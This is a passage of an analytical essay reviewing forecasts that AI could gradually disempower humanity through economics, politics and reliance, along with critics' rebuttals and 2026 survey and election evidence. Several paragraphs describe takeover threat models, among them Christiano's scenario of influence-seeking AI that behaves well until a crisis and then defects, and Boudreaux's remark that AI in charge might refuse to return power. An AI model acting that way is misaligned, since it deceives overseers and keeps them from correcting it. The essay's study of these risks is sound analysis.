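Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of taxes. Rulers who don't need taxes have less reason to bargain with taxpayers, and they can use oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. An AI-funded state might be in a similar position, but it could also do without many of the soldiers and officials that oil states still have to employ.

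The fiscal part of the comparison can be put into a formula. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use one by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of the economy:

R = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. As α approaches 1, R approaches zero. In the invented economy above, if all non-wage income counts as capital income and ε is 1, the ceiling falls from about 38% of the economy to about 13%.

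Irwin and colleagues want to make up the loss with a surcharge on the use of AI models. Firms that rent out computing power would help enforce it. The surcharge could pay for pensions and hospitals, but it would not restore citizens' leverage, and a government that depended on it would resemble an oil state more closely than before.

The comparison with oil states needs some care. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments have spent heavily on public jobs and services for citizens who have little say in how they are governed, so they are better examples of relative disempowerment. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Political scientists also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo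 followed countries over long periods and found that it generally did not. Even where the comparison works, people still run oil states, so it is better evidence that power could become concentrated than that everyone could lose it.

Votes might replace the leverage that comes from work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that people's influence depends much on paying taxes. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), he recalls Mitt Romney's remark about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax but could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people's influence comes from what they can do if the system ignores them, including refusing to work, and he expects that threat to disappear once AI can do the work.

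Pensioners are a partial test of his view. Most do no paid work, but in many democracies politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. This suggests that votes give people some power even when they don't work. The test is only partial because pensioners have working children and workers expect to become pensioners, so workers also have reasons to protect pensions.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue, at least at first. Crime might fall and public services improve, while politicians relied on AI for advice on what laws to pass, how to draft them and how to interpret existing ones. Voters could still replace the politicians, but the new ones would depend on the same systems. In the absolute version of the forecast, the state would treat people as a nuisance to be managed, under laws they couldn't understand without AI.

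Davidson does not see how this would disempower the people at the top. Presidents and company heads could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to agree on a response. Kulveit replied with the example of the British monarchy. Officials have collected customs duties in the monarch's name since about the 13th century, but the monarch has gone from having a lot of say over the money to having almost none. Kulveit expects government AI to serve the institution, with the people nominally in charge approving what it produces. If it served the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship, and other people would resist that.

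A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power so smoothly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs had the French Revolution as a warning. On this reading, the history looks more like a takeover, after which later monarchs sensibly gave up power. This is a good objection to the claim that power can slip away unnoticed, but Kulveit's example still shows that someone can keep an office and its formal powers long after other people have started making the decisions.

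### Why one system might not rescue another

Voters could demand new laws if the economy stopped serving people, and journalists and artists could turn the public against the state if it became oppressive. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why these responses might not be enough.

These systems can influence each other in any direction. Companies can lobby a government through the same channels it uses to regulate them. For decades tobacco firms used their profits to shape the law and public attitudes to smoking, and the wealth of an economy run largely by AI could be used in the same way.

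Fixing a problem in one system can also shift the burden to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People could afford to live, but they would depend on a state that no longer needs them. Davidson suggests giving people a sum of money, requiring them by law to invest it, and letting them spend only the interest, so that the state wouldn't have to redistribute income every year. People would still depend on the state, however, because a later government could change the law or seize the money.

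Finally, the same incentives everywhere give companies, states and individuals a reason to hand over a little more control or to object a little less, though none of them is plotting against humanity. AI companies resist regulation that would cut their profits, states want stronger AI than their rivals have, and some people who love an AI companion want others to stop disapproving.

One of the co-authors objected that Davidson had discussed the economy in isolation, and said that feedback between systems could easily work against people. Davidson answered that the paper had not made clear to him why systems that start out serving people wouldn't help one another continue to do so. Both may be right, because mutual reinforcement makes a change bigger without determining its direction. In the paper's argument, the direction comes from the shared incentive to replace people, so a society that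 weakened that incentive might benefit from the same feedback. The paper suggests requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and tracking how much influence people still have. But it treats limits on AI as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies and countries, the more reason they have to get round it.

### Related forecasts

Six years earlier, Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a slow loss of control that he called "going out with a whimper". His account better explains how well-meant goals could go wrong. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. It's easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help her decide what she believes. As AI improved, organisations would get more of what they measured, and the gap between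 that and what people wanted would grow. People would correct some of the measures, until the systems became too complicated for them to understand.

Christiano's second scenario depends on AI systems that seek influence for their own purposes. They behave well as long as this benefits them, then stop during a war or other crisis, when people can no longer recover from many systems failing at once. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on such systems. Christiano was also describing what might happen if developers failed to make AI that tries to do what its users want, while Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if developers succeeded.

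*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a "production web", a group of automated companies that could keep trading even if people had no wages to spend. In the story, managers start using software to help run their companies and find that it can do nearly all of their jobs. Fully automated companies work faster and prefer to deal with one another, and companies that insist on keeping people fall behind. Eventually, companies in mining, construction, power, freight and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need, so they no longer require human workers or customers.

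For a long time this makes people better off. Goods get cheaper, and many workers who lose their jobs receive generous payoffs. Later even the worried board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time the board members are sure, people depend on the companies for basic necessities and can't agree on when or how to shut them down.

The story shows how an economy could in principle carry on without customers, but it doesn't show that this would happen. The companies' goals come from software that imitated business leaders, and the owners never manage to change those goals. An owner who could still redirect her company's profits would break the loop, so Davidson's question about ownership applies here too.

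The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh is more concerned with social breakdown. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a very powerful AI causes one overwhelming event, with an "accumulative" one, in which manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and people's trust in one another. A shock that a healthier society would have survived then causes a collapse. She therefore sees the harms that AI ethicists already study as possible causes of a much larger disaster, rather than as a separate, lesser problem.

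Kasirzadeh expects institutions to become fragile, so more frequent failures would support her forecast. But in the relative version of the gradual disempowerment forecast by Kulveit and colleagues, institutions may work better than ever while people lose their influence over them. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is hard to test in advance because she does not say how much damage would bring a society to the critical point.

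Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, combines the two ideas. He borrows Kasirzadeh's definition and traces a path from capable AI to lost jobs to people who can't afford to live. He points out that the process would be hard to stop at the start because people want capable AI. His historical precedent is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and US shares briefly lost nearly a trillion dollars in value. Automated trading had spread over years before the crash, which took minutes. But prices recovered within half an hour and nobody lost lasting influence, as Chin acknowledges, so the crash is a better precedent for Kasirzadeh's sudden shock than for a gradual loss of control.

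### Would people die out?

Kulveit and colleagues write that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of land, energy and other resources. The step from disempowerment to extinction is the weakest in their argument, because people can have little influence and still be fed, as children, prisoners and the citizens of many dictatorships are.

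Davidson argues that a much richer economy could keep everyone alive for a tiny share of its output, and that people would have strong reasons to cooperate if they could see that they were going to die. A gradual process would also give them time to understand it and to use AI against it, so he thinks much of the work on the problem can wait. His rough guess, after a couple of days with the paper, is that the disempowerment of all humans while AI does what its developers intend is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Sceptics from sociology go further and expect people to resist or adapt long before they are disempowered.

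One of the authors replied under Davidson's post that the powerful might not want to spend even a small share of their wealth on ordinary people, and might prefer to fund digital minds they considered better or happier. Another said a ruler might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards, and that each such bargain would put pressure on others to make one too. He also expects safe AI to perform worse than unsafe AI, so competition could keep people from using safe AI even if it existed.

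Davidson tried to build the most convincing version of the forecast himself. In his scenario, hundreds of companies sell AI that flatters its users, people come to believe that AI deserves a growing share of the world's resources, and nobody wants to hear that this is a mistake. He found the scenario more plausible than he had expected, though it was easier for him to imagine people giving away the future than failing to notice that they were about to die.

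Pollution and resource depletion are harder to dismiss, because a small allowance for food would not protect anyone from them. In Critch and Russell's story, the automated companies use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. This threatens the owners too, so everyone wants to stop it, but by then they all rely on the same companies for food. At best, people manage to shut the companies down and live through decades of hardship, and at worst they fight them and lose. Critch has since put dates and probabilities on a similar outcome. 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important, but says in its profile that it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios are.

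## The forecast that people stop thinking and deciding for themselves

Kulveit and colleagues begin with institutions that no longer need people. Other writers think people will first get out of the habit of thinking and deciding for themselves, and only then lose control of anything larger.

Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who spent more than 20 years at the United Nations, calls this process "agency decay". She defines it in *Reclaiming Cognitive Autonomy in the Age of AI* as "a subtle yet substantive erosion of human autonomy resulting from overreliance on AI". People experiment with AI, build it into their routines, come to rely on it and perhaps become addicted. In September 2026, she warned in *Is Overreliance on AI Causing Agency Decay?* that organisations as well as individuals would suffer in the long run. In November, she added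 in *When AI Makes Unacceptable Decisions Feel Normal* that the more people use AI, the more it can shape their judgement.

She defines "overreliance" as relying on AI so much that autonomy suffers, so overreliance erodes autonomy by definition, and no observation could show otherwise. To turn the definition into a forecast, she would have to say how much use is too much. She asks readers to imagine that their AI assistant fails one morning, so that their emails go unsent, their diary is a mess and they have trouble getting to work. That would show that they depend on the assistant, but not that they have lost an ability, since they might be writing good emails themselves within a few hours.

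### How the loop works

Suppose a trainee solicitor has a chatbot summarise the contracts she used to read. The summaries are good and save her an hour a day. After a year she has seen few unusual clauses, so she is less likely to notice when a summary leaves one out. She now trusts the chatbot's reading more than her own, so she lets it suggest amendments too, and gets even less practice.

In *Cognitive Surrender*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) warns that this can end in what Steven Shaw calls surrender, when people never form a view of their own and so have nothing to compare the AI's answer with. The solicitor was offloading when she started but may have surrendered by the end without ever deciding to.

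Researchers have some evidence for the early part of the loop. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people who lost access to AI after about ten minutes of help did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. But for there to be a loop, losing skill must also make people rely on AI more, and that reliance must weaken their skills further.

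Even a real loop may stop early, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose somebody makes 100 decisions a week and hands 10 of them to AI. For every decision she hands over, the lost practice leads her to hand over another k decisions later on. If k is less than 1, the total she ends up handing over is

10 × (1 + k + k² + …) = 10 / (1 − k)

If k is 0.5, she hands over 20 decisions and then stops. If k is 0.9, she eventually hands over all 100. Both cases involve a self-reinforcing loop, but only the second matches the forecast. Walther doesn't estimate anything like k. An experiment that finds a loss of skill doesn't provide an estimate either, because people might respond to the loss by practising.

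To support the loop, researchers would have to show that people rely on AI more because they have become worse at the work. Growing reliance alone would not show this, because AI has improved very quickly and people would use a better tool more even if they had lost no skill.

Benjamin Boudreaux suggests that losing agency might feel like a relief, which would help explain why people might not notice the loop and stop. But someone who no longer does her tax return by hand may also feel relieved, and have lost nothing she wanted to keep. So people can't tell from the feeling alone whether they have lost agency or gained a harmless convenience.

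Boudreaux also told RAND that people might be unable to take back control because they no longer had the skills. He gave two other reasons that could apply even if people kept all their skills. AI systems in charge might refuse to return power, and removing them from thousands of decisions would be expensive and complicated.

In a 2026 paper, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar model a similar process mathematically for society as a whole. In their model, individuals benefit from AI recommendations in the short term, but their reliance can deplete public knowledge until it passes a tipping point and collapses. According to MIT's summary, the analysis calls for a temporary moratorium on agentic AI while knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. The cap would deliberately keep the tool worse than it could be so that people still have a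 reason to learn. The model shows that a collapse could follow from its assumptions, but it does not show that any real society is close to one.

### What the experts Elon University asked expect

Many news stories about this forecast draw on Elon University, a private university in North Carolina that has no connection with Elon Musk. For two decades its researchers have asked people who work on or study technology what they expect from it. They call these canvassings because the people who answer are not a random sample, so the percentages describe only those who replied, not experts in general.

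In summer 2022, Elon University and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, invited thousands of technology developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists to answer a survey, and 540 took part. The organisers asked them whether, by 2035, the design of AI systems would let people "easily be in control" of most of the decisions about their own lives that technology helps to make. In the resulting report, *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), 56% said no and 44% said yes. The report describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" such designs, so some of them may have been expressing a wish.

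Those who answered no mostly argued that powerful companies and governments have little reason to give users control, that people like convenience, and that the systems are too complicated for users to adjust. Those who answered yes expected customers to demand control and laws to improve. Neither side gave lost skills as a main reason. J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology and society at Cornell University, thought people in 2035 would be asking "which humans are in control", which is closer to Davidson's worry about concentrated power than to Walther's.

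The answers predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. The researchers later added a reply from ChatGPT, which predicted that designers would leave people in control.

Between December 2024 and February 2025, Elon University asked about 300 technology experts how living with AI would change twelve human capacities by 2035. According to the university's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human*, the experts expected mostly negative change in nine, including agency, deep thinking and confidence in one's own abilities. They expected mostly positive change in three: curiosity, creativity, and decision-making and problem-solving. Overall, 61% expected the change to be deep or revolutionary. Half expected the good and bad to be about equal, 23% expected change mostly for the worse, and 16% expected change mostly for the better.

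These respondents therefore expected people to get better at making decisions but lose agency. That fits poorly with the loop, in which people lose agency because they get worse at deciding. It fits better with a future in which people decide well but have little power to act on their decisions. But the respondents also expected people to think less deeply, so some of them may have had the loop in mind.

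For the third canvassing, published in April 2026, Elon invited more than 4,000 people, and 386 answered at least one question. The respondents included technologists, academics, officials and campaigners, and 62% of those who gave a location were in North America. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports that 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years. When asked how far AI would by then "influence, guide or control people's daily activities and choices for society", 19% said in nearly all activities and decisions, and another 37% said in most.

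The warning about a slow loss of control in Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026) came from essays that many respondents wrote. Janna Anderson, a co-author, summed up the main risk as a "cumulative reallocation of human agency" that leaves people less able to question decisions or even notice what has changed. According to the report, respondents worried most about losing agency, but it doesn't give the number who raised this. One anonymous computer scientist predicted that each person would keep making "the myopic choice to rely on AI" and that this might end badly. The policy analyst Adam Thierer expected people to cope as they had before.

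The respondents mostly looked to institutions for a remedy. This surprised Anderson's co-author Lee Rainie, because the questions had been written with individuals' resilience in mind. Walther suggests that people spend five minutes reviewing what they delegated that day and do one task without AI the next day, although she wants schools and laws to change too. These exercises might help the solicitor but would do little for a worker whose employer no longer needs her.

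### What the American public expects

In July 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center put the same questions about the twelve capacities to the American public. The research company SSRS surveyed 1,005 adults from a randomly recruited panel, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The center reported that on "individual agency, the ability to act independently in the world", 49% expected more negative than positive change by 2035 and 11% expected more positive than negative. A further 23% expected an even mixture, 6% expected little or no change and 12% didn't know.

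The table compares the public's answers with what the experts had expected about six months earlier.

| Capacity | Public: more negative | Public: more positive | Experts: mostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional intelligence | 55% | 9% | negative |
| Thinking deeply about complex ideas | 53% | 14% | negative |
| Thinking about one's own thinking | 53% | 10% | negative |
| Individual agency | 49% | 11% | negative |
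| Empathy and moral judgement | 49% | 8% | negative |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 48% | 16% | positive |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 45% | 17% | positive |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 43% | 17% | negative |
| Mental well-being | 42% | 12% | negative |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 42% | 9% | negative |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 41% | 9% | negative |
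| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 38% | 24% | positive |

The public was pessimistic about all twelve, and almost as pessimistic about decision-making as about agency. Another American survey, reported in December 2025 in Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren't Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans*, found a somewhat different pattern. Majorities thought AI was bad for creative thinking and relationships. Views of its effect on problem-solving and difficult decisions were more balanced, though still negative overall.

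In a 2026 survey called *Human Purpose in Peril*, nearly two-thirds of American adults said AI was likely to undermine people's "sense of purpose, agency and thinking", according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's summary. Because that figure combines three worries, it can't be compared directly with the 49% who were concerned about agency a year earlier. Someone can feel that her life has less purpose while remaining entirely in charge of it. Daily users also said they were satisfied with how useful AI was to them.

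These surveys all measure expectations. A poll of a thousand Americans is much better evidence of what Americans fear than a canvassing of experts is of what experts fear, but neither shows whether the fears will come true.

### Design, ability and influence

The questions changed so much between 2022 and 2026 that the answers can't show a trend. In 2022 Elon and Pew asked whether AI would be designed to let people stay in control. A respondent could answer yes but still expect people to lose control, because hardly anyone would use the excellent controls that companies built. Another could answer no but trust courts and regulators to keep people in charge.

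In 2025 Elon asked experts and the public about human capacities, most of which are abilities or states of mind. Agency was on the same list as creativity and curiosity, so respondents may have read "the ability to act independently" as a personal skill, like being able to get by without a chatbot, but they could equally have been thinking about power. The 2026 canvassing question was about influence, and its wording covers almost anything. Respondents could have chosen the same answer whether they were thinking of a weather app that influences whether people take an umbrella or a mortgage algorithm that controls whether someone can buy a house.

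The main result in 2022 was that 56% doubted that designers would make control easy. In 2026, it was that 56%, coincidentally the same share, expected AI to influence, guide or control most or nearly all of what people do. Someone who read only the headlines could easily mistake these for the same forecast.

News coverage often blurs the distinction between lost skill and lost control even more. The student outlet Elon News Network reported the 2026 canvassing as a warning about people "slowly losing control and relying too heavily on AI for decisions", although no multiple-choice question had asked whether people would lose control. A news agency story carried by GovTech focused instead on lost intelligence, saying the same report's biggest threat was "superstupidity". Futurist Roger Spitz, one of the respondents, used the word to mean a dangerous dependence on systems that people don't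 understand.

Elon University's own publicity has also blurred the difference between losing skills and losing control. Announcing its 2022 results, the university quoted Russ White, who predicted that people "could lose the ability to make decisions" and end up under the control of a much smaller group. He was forecasting a loss of skill followed by a loss of control, but the quotation appeared under a headline result about how companies would design their products. In 2025 the university instead treated control as a skill when it published its poll as *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* and counted agency among the abilities. People may well lose control because they have lost skills, but surveys need to ask about the two separately to measure how likely that is.

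### Writing, calculators and search engines

The best reason to doubt Walther's warning is that people have heard similar ones before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of a king who rejects the gift of writing because he thinks it will make people forgetful and let them seem wise when they are not. In the 1970s and 1980s, many American parents and teachers feared that calculators would stop children learning arithmetic. In 2008, the writer Nicholas Carr asked in *The Atlantic* whether Google was making people stupid.

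The warnings were partly right about skills. Few people today could recite an epic poem, and in 2011 the psychologist Betsy Sparrow and her colleagues found that people remembered less of what they expected a computer to save, though they were better at remembering where to find it. But when Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in 1986, they found that pupils who used them alongside ordinary lessons generally did at least as well with pencil and paper as pupils who didn't. The exception was children of about nine or ten, whose basic skills suffered. Schools could respond by teaching arithmetic first and allowing calculators later, which prevented any cycle of weaker skills and greater reliance.

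The warnings were much less accurate as predictions that people would lose control. Writing let people keep accounts, publish laws and hold officials to their promises. The psychologist Lauren Richmond told New Scientist that offloading can make people more accurate and free them for harder problems, although they tend to "mentally delete" what they offload.

Those who fear AI reply, much as Kirschner does, that it takes over judgement as well as storage and arithmetic. Pillay calls AI an "active participant" in people's thinking, and IEEE Computer Society's *Cognitive Offloading* similarly points to AI's ability to solve problems independently. Plato's Socrates also complains that a written text can't answer questions, but a chatbot can.

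Judgement is harder to separate from other tasks than this reply suggests. Osmani counts search engines and satellite navigation as harmless offloading, but a search engine ranks pages by how relevant they seem and a satnav selects the route, and both tasks involve judgement. Paul Jones, an information scientist at the University of North Carolina, observed in the 2022 canvassing that people can override a search engine's defaults but mostly don't. If people have delegated this kind of judgement for 25 years without losing control of their lives, delegating judgement can't by itself be what makes AI dangerous.

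AI's breadth is a better reason to expect something new. When calculators took over long division, pupils still had to work out which numbers to divide, and they could spend the time they saved on that. A chatbot can work that out too and explain the answer. According to a 2026 essay published by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, earlier delegation did no harm because people moved on to more valuable work and kept learning. But the essay argues that AI weakens the incentive to learn, which turns a virtuous circle into a vicious one. This holds only if there is no harder work left that people want to do or that somebody requires of them.

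Physical fitness may be a closer precedent than any of the three. Cars and machines took over most of the walking and lifting that kept people fit, and unfit people have more reason to drive. Many people did become less fit, and those who wanted to stay strong had to start exercising on purpose. But hardly anyone would say drivers have lost control of their lives, and most drivers would not give up their cars.

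In 2010 Pew and Elon asked technology experts about Carr's worry, and about three-quarters agreed that using the internet would have made people more intelligent by 2020. So these surveys of experts don't always produce alarm. The gloomier answers since 2022 may reflect something the respondents see in AI that they did not see in Google, but they may also reflect who chose to answer, or a general loss of faith in technology companies.

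Boudreaux's own experience supports both sides. He told RAND that his agency had grown in many ways, because he can now write apps and build simulations, which he never thought he could do. But he writes down his own ideas before he asks a chatbot anything, because he worries that he would otherwise accept whatever it gave him.

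## The view that people will resist, adapt or gain power

CBS News said in an October headline that gradual disempowerment "may be the hardest to stop" of the AI doom scenarios. Critics doubt this for different reasons. Some expect people to fight back when they see what they are losing. Others expect people to manage AI through laws and in workplaces, as they managed earlier machines. Still others think people usually gain power when they hand work to AI.

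### Why people might fight back

People who lose their jobs to AI lose influence, but they may also vote for politicians who restrict automation. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh count only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks they treat technology as a force acting on a passive society, and he describes several ways society could change the outcome.

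People act on what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. A sound bank can fail if enough customers think it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, the public may turn against AI because it blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused.

Beliefs have political effects once people organise around them. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months, partly over AI, and won a contract that stops studios from making writers use AI. Jedlička points out that AI now threatens skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, to organise against these professionals.

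Countries will respond differently too. The European Union has strict AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party can control both companies and public debate, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary rules. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. Early decisions about who may run and modify AI models could also be as hard to undo as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over how far apart the rails of a track should be.

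Psychologists call the urge to win back a freedom that people feel they are losing "reactance". A nurse whose scheduling software dictates her breaks may start ignoring it, even if the schedule is good. But people also become attached to machines. In a controlled study that Jedlička cites, children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and sought comfort from them when separated from their mothers.

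Technologists use "singularity" for a point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect that point to arrive. The upheaval has to be big enough to change how companies build AI or how governments control it. Ordinary protests and slow regulation don't count. A social singularity could happen before the technology exists and even prevent it, which would make the prediction self-defeating.

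Jedlička is right that the forecasts contain little conflict, but he overstates the point. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate, and explain why they might fail. Resistance to machines has had mixed results. The British government sent troops against the Luddites and hanged some of them, but the machines stayed in use. Farm labourers who broke threshing machines had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that those machines did not return on the old scale.

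Some of Jedlička's mechanisms could even speed up the loss of control, because people may defend an AI they love, and early choices can lock in dependence as easily as safeguards. He accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power, and that events could follow the gradual forecast for a long time before unrest broke out. The second possibility makes his view hard to refute, because after a decade without unrest he could still say that a revolt was coming.

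### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a less dramatic forecast in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were, changing the world over decades and leaving people in charge.

In their account, researchers first invent a method, then companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations change how they work to benefit. The last step is usually the slowest. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because factories had to be redesigned around production lines before it helped much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

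Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people who have to approve every AI decision either start approving them without checking or lose out to less careful competitors. They instead favour audits, automatic shut-offs, strict limits on what a system can access, and actions that people can reverse. They predict that a growing share of human work will be instructing and supervising AI systems, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

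Slow adoption gives people longer to respond, but it doesn't refute gradual disempowerment, which could also take decades. The important claim is therefore that people will keep control. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists mass surveillance, concentrated power and democratic decline among the risks of normal AI, and calls them extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential". Someone could accept that assessment and still expect relative disempowerment, so the two sides are closer than they seem.

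AI has improved enormously since the essay appeared, but this doesn't by itself count against the essay's argument, which is about how quickly society changes, however good the models are. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (September 2025) told readers who had accepted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing that they might have misunderstood it.

The speed of adoption is a better test, and adoption in software has been fast. Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work, which is the kind of job Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but the change took only a few years. An AI company is among the easiest places to adopt AI, so this is weak evidence of how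 quickly hospitals or courts will adopt it.

They also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. This has roughly held so far. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems statistically tied on questions from May to August 2026, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* for the forecasting platform Metaculus. But the professionals led by 20 points per question in spring 2025, so the prediction may not hold much longer.

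Narayanan (2026) said in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework was correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that automates AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. It is unclear how close AI is to doing this. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had written on their own.

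Kapoor and colleagues have also become less confident that existing institutions will cope as they are. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control of AI "does not require drastic policy interventions". In November 2026 they and Bommasani wrote that adapting to AI would take "dramatic institutional change", and founded a research organisation to work on this. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace.

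The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything people can do, and do it better. This leaves out a lot, such as laws that can require a human judge even if a machine would judge better. But theahura also says that AI could learn to manage other AI systems, which is a real problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because companies may then automate the supervising jobs too.

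### When delegating adds to agency

A tenant who gets an eviction notice and can't afford a lawyer may not know that she can contest it. If a chatbot explains the notice and helps her write to the court, she has more control over where she lives, even though she has handed over most of the legal work. The apps that Boudreaux can now build are a similar case.

Chin and colleagues' definition of control allows a more exact version of this argument. If S is the set of systems a person can use, the goals she controls are

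C(S) = {g : f(g, s) = yes for some s in S}

Adding a chatbot to S can't remove any goal from C(S), because she can ignore the chatbot and still use everything she used before. It may also let her reach new goals.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose building AI systems that get better at doing research with people, instead of systems that improve themselves without human involvement. They think this is safer and easier to achieve, and would make people more capable too. Narayanan, who ended his July lecture with a similar hope, advises people to build skills that complement AI now because he expects it to amplify what they can do.

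The argument can fail because the formula assumes that the old systems stay available. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how Google changed the way add-ons work in its Chrome browser. Volunteers had long maintained lists of things for the browser to block. The lists survived, but Chrome could no longer run them in full, so users lost an option even though nobody banned it. Similarly, if banks close their branches because most customers use AI assistants, a customer who dislikes the assistants can't simply ignore them.

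The tenant's landlord can use AI too, and if his is better, she may be more likely to lose than before either of them had it. An assistant can also limit her choices by deciding which options to show her. Boudreaux calls this "agenda control" and told RAND that it would be practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options it left out.

So delegation can add to agency, and how much people delegate is a poor measure of how much agency they have lost. But the tenant's success in court doesn't show whether her employer or her government still needs her.

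### What resistance achieved in 2026

People resisted AI in many ways in 2026, but few of their efforts were aimed at delegation. Schools were the clearest exception. In September New York City announced a ban on generative AI for students in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). They are the country's two largest school districts. If teachers can enforce the rules, children will delegate less of their thinking in class, but the rules have much less effect on homework.

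On 3 November American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). The votes limited those problems, but people in a town that keeps out a data centre can still use chatbots that run elsewhere. Enough such votes might slow delegation to AI by making computing scarce and expensive, but there is no sign of this yet.

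In the midterm elections on the same day, candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, but that strong AI laws had become much more likely. Such laws would still need President Trump's signature. So far politicians have stated intentions, but the elections have not led to any measure that reduces delegation to AI.

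*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, China's account of the meeting said AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Two months before the meeting, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports, Trump had told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", a belief that would give a president a strong reason not to hold back AI development.

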